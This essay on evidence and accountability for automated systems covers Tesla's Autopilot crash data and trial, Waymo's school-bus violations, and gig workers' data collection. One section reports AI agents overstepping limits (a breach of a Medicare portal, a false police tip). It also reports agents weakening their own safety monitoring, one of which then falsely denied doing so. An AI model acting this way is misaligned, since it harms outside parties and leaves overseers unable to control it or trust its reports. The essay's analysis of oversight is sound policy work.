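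They hired an anonymous hacker called greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to check its contents, but he objected because starting it could overwrite the evidence. In October he opened a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data that the car had marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

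He used the data to make a video showing that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph a car covers roughly 91 feet a second, so these detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that other log data showed the radar detecting the parked car from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

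Both sides claimed the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer said it proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car detected an obstacle and failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. These readings are compatible, and the jury eventually divided the blame accordingly.

### What the judge found about the missing data

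The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had hidden the snapshot deliberately. They said that someone had tried to delete it from the servers, that Tesla had persuaded the highway patrol investigator not to request it, and that the company had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the judge either to decide the case in their favor or to treat it as established that the car was defective.

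Tesla admitted that it had held the data all along, but called its failure to find them a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. It said that it had searched diligently and that its statements had been sincere, and it offered to pay the costs it had caused. Its lawyer later described the episode to Thadani and Siddiqui as a "ridiculous perfect storm".

Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled on the dispute in April 2025, in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*. She found that Tesla had negligently failed to locate and produce evidence in its possession, but she was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy them. She ordered Tesla to repay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs connected with the snapshot and the video, but refused the harsher penalties.

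A severe penalty required both bad faith and real harm to the plaintiffs' case. Bloom found little harm beyond delay and expense, because the plaintiffs had all the data three months before the trial. Their own specialist had recovered it. Plaintiffs who recover missing evidence thus weaken their argument for punishing the company that failed to produce it, while those who never find it may be unable to prove it existed. Making the company repay costs is fair to plaintiffs who recover the evidence, but it does little to discourage a careless search, since the company pays only if someone else finds what it missed.

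In October 2025, another Florida judge reached a harsher conclusion about Tesla in a separate state case. CleanTechnica (2025) reported that the judge found Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" towards two 2023 orders to produce documents. Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of testing material four days before the hearing. The judge's finding concerned different documents and does not show that Tesla hid the Key Largo snapshot.

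### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The $329 million in some headlines, including Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, also includes McGee's share of the compensation.

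It is unclear how much the missing data influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. But the plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and monitored drivers better, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* suggests that the jury agreed. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial partly because the jury had heard the evidence about data. According to its motion, Bloom had ruled that punitive damages could not be based on how the company handled data after the crash, because this had not contributed to the injuries.

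Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would be about $127 million, based on Tesla's figure of $42.3 million in compensation. Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

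Without the data, the jury would not have seen what the car detected, though the data may not have determined the amount. The plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract them from a similar crash today.

### When nobody outside the company knows

An AI agent's mistake may leave only a log entry, whereas a car crash usually leaves an injured person, a damaged vehicle and a police report.

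In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had received the tip, which ended up as spam, so in one sense they held the record from the beginning, but they had no reason to think an AI had written it or to ask Anthropic about it.

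What the public knows about such incidents depends heavily on what the companies choose to disclose. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and Anthropic published its own investigation that month. Both deserve some credit. But outsiders cannot tell how many incidents the companies missed or chose not to publish, and Bovens would point out that briefing the public voluntarily does not amount to accountability.

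An agent may also interfere with the monitoring meant to record it. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said it had no satisfying explanation. An agent should therefore not be able to edit its own log.

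### Preserving the data and reporting on time

A duty to preserve data has to last long enough for someone to request the data. The Key Largo plaintiffs requested the snapshot four years after the crash, more than three years after the EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have ended. A better rule would start automatically when a system may have caused an injury and last until the deadline for lawsuits has passed. It should also stop the car from marking its own copy for deletion. None of this would have helped in Cruise's case, because Cruise did preserve its video.

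Reporting deadlines limit the time between learning of an incident and reporting it. NHTSA's deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, which works for robotaxis because a collision is hard to miss. If the same rule applied to agents, a company could take two months to notice an incident, report it the next day, and still be on time. The rule therefore also needs to require companies to review their agents' actions on outside websites within a fixed period.

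Under SB 53, a California law of 2025, developers of the most capable AI models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a false police tip would probably not qualify. For minor incidents, we think the first report should go to the owner of the affected website, who can check for damage and may have useful logs. If the agent identified itself and its operator to each site, the owner could start asking questions without waiting for the company.

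Deadlines are also of little use if the report is wrong. Cruise filed its first report on time, but the report was incomplete. NHTSA could establish the omission because it had the video to compare with the text, and the prosecution mattered because it attached a penalty to the report's content. Regulators should ask for both the video and a written summary of the worst thing it shows.

### Keeping a copy elsewhere

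Independent custody means someone other than the company holds the evidence. The computer in the highway patrol's storage room helped the Key Largo plaintiffs more than any of their requests to Tesla did. But the patrol had held the computer since 2019 without being able to read it, and the patrol's investigator had gone to Tesla for help. Custody therefore has to include a way to read the data, such as a published format or a duty on the company to give investigators the software and any keys.

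Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises Tesla owners to make sure that nobody touches the car's computer after a serious crash, and to keep a forensic chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. The lawyer Mike Nelson warned that an insurer may write off the car and sell it for salvage. In one of his cases, the parts were "strewn all over North America", according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). This advice helps only people who own the car, because a robotaxi's passenger or a pedestrian it has hit cannot have the car held as evidence.

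The developer of an AI agent, which leaves no wrecked computer for the police to store, could keep the agent's log as a hash chain and regularly send a regulator the latest fingerprint. Sending the whole log would give outsiders more to examine, but would also expose users' private instructions to another organisation. A fingerprint reveals nothing about users, but it doesn't help if the company loses the log. At Key Largo, the confirmation stored in the car contained none of the crash data, but it proved that Tesla had received them.

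### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to let outsiders examine the data inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering specific work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

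Embedded evaluators can avoid some of the problems at Cruise and Tesla. They can read internal messages as well as logs, without having to guess which file to request, and may notice when a public statement leaves out something staff already know. However, six people cannot review everything a large company's agents do, and evaluators studying a model's general risks might never come across one false police tip.

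Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their authority. A bank examiner works for a public body that can order the bank to change its conduct, but METR is there by agreement and can impose no penalty beyond bad publicity. Its findings would still need to reach a regulator, court or customer with the power to act on them.

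The right to publish is therefore important, and so are the exceptions to it. Some redactions are reasonable, since a report could reveal a security weakness or a user's private data. But a company that decides alone what is confidential can remove the one sentence that explains an incident, much as the public version of a crash report can omit the narrative. We think evaluators should be able to mark every cut, describe in general terms what is missing, and say publicly if they disagree with it. They should also be free to tell an affected third party immediately, before any negotiation over the published text. A few weeks' delay may not harm a research report, but it would have kept the Australian government waiting even longer.

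## Outside cameras: robotaxis and school buses in Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on and off. The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses to record drivers who don't stop. In the 2025–26 school year, they also recorded Waymo's robotaxis illegally passing buses at least 25 times. Waymo had no control over what the cameras recorded or who received the footage.

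### A phone video and 519 buses

The case began in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A phone video spread online. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. That might explain why the car started moving, but it then drove along the whole left side of the bus, where the stop arm was.

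NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Atlanta video prompted the Austin school district's police to review their own footage, Assistant Chief Travis Pickford said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. No bus driver had reported a Waymo, but by the end of October the district knew of 12 violations.

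The cameras are on all 519 of the district's buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out possible violations and sends the video to a contractor, BusPatrol, whose staff discard the weak cases. The district's police make the final decision and mail a $300 citation to the vehicle's registered owner. Because a city ordinance makes the owner responsible, they can cite a Waymo even though it has no driver, which the San Bruno officers could not do.

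The system had been sending citations to Waymo before anyone at the district noticed a pattern. A dozen citations to one company are easy to miss among several thousand, and the police looked for them only after a stranger's video from Georgia prompted them to.

BusPatrol charges the district nothing up front and recovers its costs from the fines, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. The company therefore has a financial reason to flag too many vehicles. But the police check each video, and the district released the Waymo footage, so journalists could check it too. The journalists could see children in six of the videos.

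### The district asks Waymo to stop

On 29 October the district's lawyers asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, the total for seven citations. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates".

A second letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), followed on 20 November. It listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's reassurance. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

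Waymo refused to take its robotaxis off the roads at school times. It disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and believed that its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). One reasonable argument for this position is that, without the robotaxis, some of their passengers would travel in cars with human drivers, who pass school buses too. But the district could not check Waymo's comparison, because it depended on figures that only Waymo had.

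Waymo also had alternatives to stopping the service. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could have put human safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses.

The district had no power to make Waymo do any of this, but NHTSA could demand answers. Four days after the letter, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would pause, had a fix, and would file a recall. On 3 December NHTSA sent a much longer demand, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked for video of every incident, synchronised with the path the car had planned, and an explanation of each decision that led to a possible violation. A company that fails to answer such a request can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

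Because of the outside cameras, a regulator had a reason to request Waymo's internal records and could ask about specific incidents.

### A recall of cars already updated

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them had already received the new software between 5 and 17 November.

The recall was valuable because it explained why cars that had stopped for school buses then drove on, which video alone could not show. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the actions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The November update gave priority to staying still.

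The report also shows that Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, which had not led to a citation. In October its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of such events. Waymo decided to release the fix early on 30 October, a day after the district's first letter. The timing may be a coincidence, because the engineers had already identified the fault, but NHTSA's inquiry was also under way by then.

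In its recall report, Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault. The district had recorded 19 violations by the same date, 14 November, so the report leaves at least seven unexplained. The videos also suggest more than one kind of mistake. Some cars stopped and then drove on, as the report describes, but some did not stop at all, and others passed one stop arm before braking beside the bus.

The five violations after 5 November may have involved cars that still had the old software, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, three days after the last of the 19 violations. The district was therefore a little hasty in citing those five as proof that the update was not working.

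The later violations are much stronger evidence. The district had cited Waymo 20 times by 1 December, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, bringing the total to 24. Another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January. The latest publicly known case in Austin was on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

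### What happened on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation in January 2026. This federal agency investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the violations in detail.

At about 7.55 am on 12 January, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider.

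An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The NTSB does not give a source for every fact, but most of them could have come from only one place:

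| Fact | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The lights were flashing and the stop arms were out | Bus cameras |
| The Waymo stopped, waited and drove on | Bus cameras |
| Five other vehicles passed the bus | Bus cameras |
| The Waymo requested help, and the words of its question | Waymo's records |
| A worker in Michigan answered "No" | Waymo's records |
| What the worker could see, and for how long | Waymo's records, if it kept them |

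The Waymo's cameras probably recorded much of what the bus cameras recorded, but the reverse is not true. In the bus footage, this violation looks the same as the fault covered by the recall, because in both cases the car stops correctly and then leaves too early. An investigator with only that footage would suspect that the November update had failed. Waymo's records suggest instead that the car accepted a person's word that the bus was not active, and an update that tells the car to stay still for an active school bus may not prevent that.

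The worker was wrong and, as the human nearest to the decision, is easy to blame. But the answer may have depended on a poor picture or a few seconds' delay, and neither would be the worker's fault. We would also want to know why the software could not recognise the signals itself, and why one mistaken answer was enough to send the car past two extended stop arms. In December, before the incident, NHTSA had demanded information on the criteria for letting a car proceed, the design of the screen that remote workers use, and any video of their involvement. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about remote workers at several companies.

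Besides the Waymo under investigation, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus that morning, three of them before the Waymo sent its query. Anyone who saw only the clip of the Waymo would get a misleading impression of who was endangering the students.

Still, the Waymo warrants a more thorough investigation, since the rest of the fleet may handle a remote worker's answer the same way.

### More than 7,000 other violations

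Austin ISD police cited far more human drivers than Waymo vehicles. They had issued more than 7,000 citations since the start of the school year, and 24 of them, or about 0.34%, went to Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

This does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, because there are far fewer of them. To compare the two, one has to know how often each meets a stopped bus. A rate is the number of violations divided by the number of encounters, so:

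Waymo's rate ÷ the average rate = Waymo's share of violations ÷ Waymo's share of encounters

Waymo's share of violations is about one in 290. Everything then depends on its share of encounters, which nobody has published:

| If Waymo's share of encounters is | its violation rate is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about a third of the average |
| 1 in 290 | the same as the average |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3.4 times the average |
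| 1 in 2,900 | about 10 times the average |

The same 24 citations are thus compatible with both Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers and Koopman's rough estimate that its record is perhaps ten times worse. Koopman does not show his calculation. Given the Austin figures, the estimate would be right only if robotaxis made up about one in every 2,900 vehicles that came upon a stopped bus.

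In December, NHTSA told Waymo to report the missing number, which is how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. The district might be able to estimate Waymo's share of the traffic at stopped buses without the company's help. Its police could take a random sample of bus stops from the footage and count every vehicle, including those that obeyed the law. The sample would have to be large, because if one vehicle in 1,000 is a Waymo, the police would need to count about 30,000 vehicles to find 30 Waymos.

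Pickford preferred to compare repeat citations. About 98% of people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo received 24. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet probably meets more stopped buses in a day than most drivers do in a month, and because a driver cited in December had only a few weeks to get another citation. But Pickford has a point about learning, since a software correction reaches the whole fleet and the first few citations should have been enough. The fines were unlikely to persuade Waymo, since 25 of them total $7,500.

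The district's own claim of success has a similar problem. School Transportation News reported that violations had fallen from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000, and the district's transport director attributed the drop to fewer repeat offenders. However, the district had already issued more than 6,700 citations between August and roughly the end of November. The lower figure therefore seems to cover only part of a school year, and violations may not have fallen at all.

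Waymo has also stressed that none of its violations caused a collision, but this is weak evidence of safety. According to NHTSA, vehicles other than the bus struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, while Austin's drivers alone commit thousands of violations in a few months. A death would therefore be unlikely in 25 violations, even if the driving were very bad.

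### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. A query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

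The incidents after the update show that it did not solve the whole problem, but it may still have made incidents less frequent. Comparing the totals before and after would be misleading because the two periods have very different lengths. Waymo says the fault spread through its fleet in mid-September, about nine weeks before it finished the update, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If, for example, there had been 40 incidents in the nine weeks before and 60 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.2. Excluding school holidays would make the fall smaller, though still substantial.

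Fleet growth is a less convincing explanation than Waymo's total vehicle count suggests, because the query covers only fifth-generation vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by the end of November 2026, but there are now slightly fewer fifth-generation vehicles than the 3,067 in the school bus recall. Their exposure to school buses could have grown only if each car drove more, or drove in places with more school buses.

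Better reporting could matter more. Few people were looking for robotaxis near school buses before the Atlanta video. Afterwards, police, parents and journalists were looking for them, and NHTSA had ordered Waymo to list every incident it knew of.

Austin's figures are less vulnerable to this problem, because the same cameras recorded every bus throughout. They caught 19 violations in the twelve and a half weeks to 14 November and six in the nearly nine weeks to 14 January, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.7. If the schools were closed for three of those nine weeks, the later rate was closer to one a week. The only violation made public after that was the one in March. We read this as a partial improvement at first and perhaps a larger one later, although the numbers are small enough that chance may have played a part.

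Most of the known violations in Austin came before the update, whereas NHTSA found the opposite overall. The regulator must be counting many incidents from other cities, or incidents that never led to a citation. The public cannot tell which, because NHTSA's filing marks both the number of incidents from Waymo and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The filing lists only eight citations from Austin, and Bot Mutiny could not explain why that differs from the district's 19.

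Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents may all have happened between November and March. In Austin, the lack of citations is also fairly good evidence of improvement because every bus has cameras, though the schools were closed for the summer. It is much weaker evidence in a city without bus cameras. Koopman observes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody catching a robotaxi in the act. The case that Waymo's monitoring found in September 2025 had not led to a citation, so the company could know of violations for which it had not been cited.

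NHTSA can resolve this if Waymo has answered its questions fully. The agency needs the date of each incident, the software version in the car, and the number of encounters each month. Publishing the monthly rates would let the district check what Waymo told it in 2025, while revealing little about how the software works.

Austin police also observed the cars in person. At monthly meetings in 2025, they told Waymo that its vehicles were disregarding officers' directions, and Waymo said it was making progress. A year later, it recalled its entire driverless fleet, partly because the cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The officers had noticed the problem early, but their remarks in meetings put much less pressure on Waymo to act than 19 videos did.

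### A collision with two sets of cameras

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A school surveillance camera and the car both recorded the collision.

This time Waymo itself informed NHTSA, on the same day, so the regulator did not have to learn of the crash from the media or a school district. Five days later, Waymo filed the crash report that federal rules require. The reporting order covers crashes, so a car can illegally pass school buses repeatedly and never appear in those reports if it doesn't hit anyone. Outside cameras are most important for discovering such violations. After a collision with an injury, they are more useful for checking the company's account.

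The NTSB used both sets of video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign when the girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. A remote worker in Novi called the emergency services.

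NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), issued when the regulator opened its investigation five days after the crash, gives a slightly different account, in which the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The difference may affect how cautious the car should have been, because a driver who sees a queue of cars outside a school at half past eight should expect children to get out of them, while one double-parked vehicle is a weaker warning. The school's camera is valuable because it shows the scene from a position that Waymo did not choose.

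But the school's camera cannot replace the car's records. The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet earlier. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The Waymo's speed log would show whether it was speeding in the slower zone, and NHTSA has said it will examine whether the car obeyed posted limits.

Waymo said the braking had significantly reduced the speed of the impact and presented this as evidence of its system's safety, according to School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. That may be right, since quick braking reduces harm, but it doesn't answer NHTSA's question of whether the car should have been driving more slowly before the girl appeared.

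## People who collect evidence on the systems that judge or watch them

When Uber's software offers a driver a trip, it has already chosen the driver and set the pay. A camera in the street could record the car but not those decisions. The driver sees one offer at a time on a phone and has to guess what other drivers are getting.

Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed 25% of the fare. Early in 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that drivers no longer see what a passenger paid for a trip and that Uber forbids them to ask. One driver who did ask learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that paid the driver £32.

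### What gig workers want to record

Drivers like these are gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through an online platform. For *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers* (2024), De Los Santos, Do and colleagues interviewed 16 people who found work such as writing, data entry and customer service on the platform Upwork. After each 30- to 45-minute interview, the researchers showed the worker mock-ups of three tools. One recorded unpaid work and its effect on hourly earnings, another collected reviews of clients, and the third tracked well-being and suggested breaks.

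None of the 16 participants knew what sousveillance meant, but all had practised it under the researchers' definition, which covers any collection of data about clients or platforms, such as looking up a client on LinkedIn. Over half had used such research to avoid scams. Some treated missing information as a warning and did not apply for work if a client had no reviews.

The workers wanted better ways to check whether clients were genuine and whether reviews were reliable. One had been underpaid by a client with a five-star rating. Several wanted to use time-tracking software, which clients often impose on workers, for their own benefit. But they worried that this would take extra time and might break platform rules or confidentiality agreements. Some thought a client would see record-keeping as a sign of distrust, or blame them if confidential information leaked. One worker expected to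 "get depressed" at seeing how much of the work was unpaid.

De Los Santos and colleagues recommend that tools obtain clients' consent and focus on things workers can control, rather than on low wages. This might protect working relationships and morale, but it would make the tools much less useful for accountability. A client who underpays people has good reason to refuse consent, and low pay is what a worker would most need to prove. The study is also more informative about watching clients than about watching software. Nobody has yet built the three tools.

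### Four hundred delivery riders

Suppose a delivery app pays riders over 50 £1 an hour less than younger riders for the same work. An older rider cannot discover this from her own records, because they don't show what younger riders earn. Comparing her pay with one younger colleague's is little help, since earnings also depend on area, shifts and luck. If these other factors make riders' average hourly earnings vary with a standard deviation of £2, the older rider will still earn more in about 36% of such comparisons.

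Larger groups average out much of this variation. With n riders in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is £2 × √(2/n):

| Riders in each group | Standard error | Where the measured gap will fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.83 | From £4.54 in the older rider's favour to £6.54 against |
| 20 | £0.63 | From £0.24 in the older riders' favour to £2.24 against |
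| 200 | £0.20 | From £0.61 to £1.39 against the older riders |

Two riders can learn almost nothing about the gap, while 400 can measure it fairly well.

The calculation assumes that each rider's earnings are independent of the others'. If all the older riders work in one town and its biggest restaurant closes, their earnings fall together, and 200 riders provide much less information than 200 independent ones would. Blaming the app for the gap also requires assuming that the groups are otherwise alike, but older riders might earn less because they avoid late shifts, for example.

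Relying on volunteers can also bias the results. Suppose the app treats everyone equally, and half the riders in each age group earn £11 an hour and half earn £13. Younger riders join the study regardless of their pay, but older riders who earn £11 suspect discrimination and are three times as likely to join as those who earn £13. The older volunteers then average £11.50 and the younger ones £12, so the study finds a 50p gap that does not exist. Recruiting thousands more riders in the same way would only make the false result look more certain.

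### Pooling drivers' records in Colorado

FairFare is a web tool that pools American Uber drivers' records. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (*FairFare*, 2025) developed it with a Colorado union whose transparency bill had failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union wanted to measure Uber's take rate, the share of the passenger's price that the company keeps.

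The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers objected that they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. The researchers therefore used Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data once a driver logs in. To check Argyle's figures, one researcher drove for Uber while another rode as the passenger, and Argyle's records matched what both saw in the app.

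The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30%, which is probably too high for all rides because the researchers removed those on which Uber lost money. The rate peaked at about 44% around 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber was taking 55%, but the actual figure for those drivers was 33%. The pooled records therefore gave drivers evidence against the company and also showed that they had overestimated its share.

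Colorado's governor signed a transparency bill in June 2024. Since February 2025, the law has required ride-hailing apps to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Organisers said that FairFare had helped them negotiate, but Calacci and colleagues could not trace any phrase in the law to their data. The researchers interviewed only two organisers, who hoped to keep working with them, so politeness probably influenced their answers somewhat.

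The organisers found extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber kept at least 80%, more persuasive than averages. One such ride proves that the software allows it, but the pooled records are needed to establish whether it is common.

### Asking Uber for the data

In Britain and the EU, people can demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The right comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, makes these requests on behalf of drivers. Binns and colleagues used the data Uber provided in response to study 258 British drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

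A typical response contained 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by time. Uber had also changed its records in February 2022, which left a year without usable passenger fares.

Adjusted for inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. The hours include time spent waiting for a trip, and the pay is before fuel, insurance and other costs. Of the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

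Uber had said that its average share of fares remained stable, and the drivers' data showed that its mean share was still 25%. But the median was 29%, its share on some trips was over 50%, and it tended to take a larger share of expensive fares. On other trips, Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber's statement about its average and the drivers' suspicions about particular trips were therefore both justified.

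The 258 drivers were volunteers from a population of about 100,000, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. Their ages looked fairly typical, with 58% under 40 compared with 52% in an earlier study that used Uber's own records, but age is a weak indicator of grievances. Comparing the 114 drivers with their own earlier earnings is more convincing, because it removes lasting differences between them, such as where they prefer to work. But it leaves out drivers who quit, who may have fared worse.

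Still, the comparison does not prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall. If each driver's result were an independent coin toss, 93 losses out of 114 would be almost impossible. But all 114 drivers worked in much the same market, so fewer passengers or more new drivers could have lowered everyone's pay at once. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

### Accounts that ask the questions

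Test accounts let investigators choose what to ask a system instead of depending on what happened to volunteers. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson ran 43 copies of Uber's passenger app for four weeks. They placed the copies at simulated locations around downtown San Francisco and midtown Manhattan and compared the prices shown at the same moment. They found that Uber divided each city into areas, set surge prices (the higher prices it charges at busy times) separately for each area, and updated them every five minutes.

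Test accounts avoid relying on aggrieved volunteers and let the investigator vary one detail at a time, but they are hard to make realistic. An empty passenger account can request a price, but a driver's account needs a licensed person with a car who accepts actual trips.

This matters more now than in 2015. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. A new account has no history of either, so it may receive different offers than the account of someone who has driven for ten years. We would use test accounts to see how a system responds to a particular change, and workers' records to check whether that response affects many people.

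### Counting cameras from the street

People often do not know where the cameras that watch them are. In *Surveilling Surveillance*, Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021) used Google Street View images to estimate how many cameras were visible from the road in 16 large cities. They chose 100,000 random points on each city's roads and took one image at each, facing one side of the street. Software marked possible cameras, and human annotators removed the false alarms.

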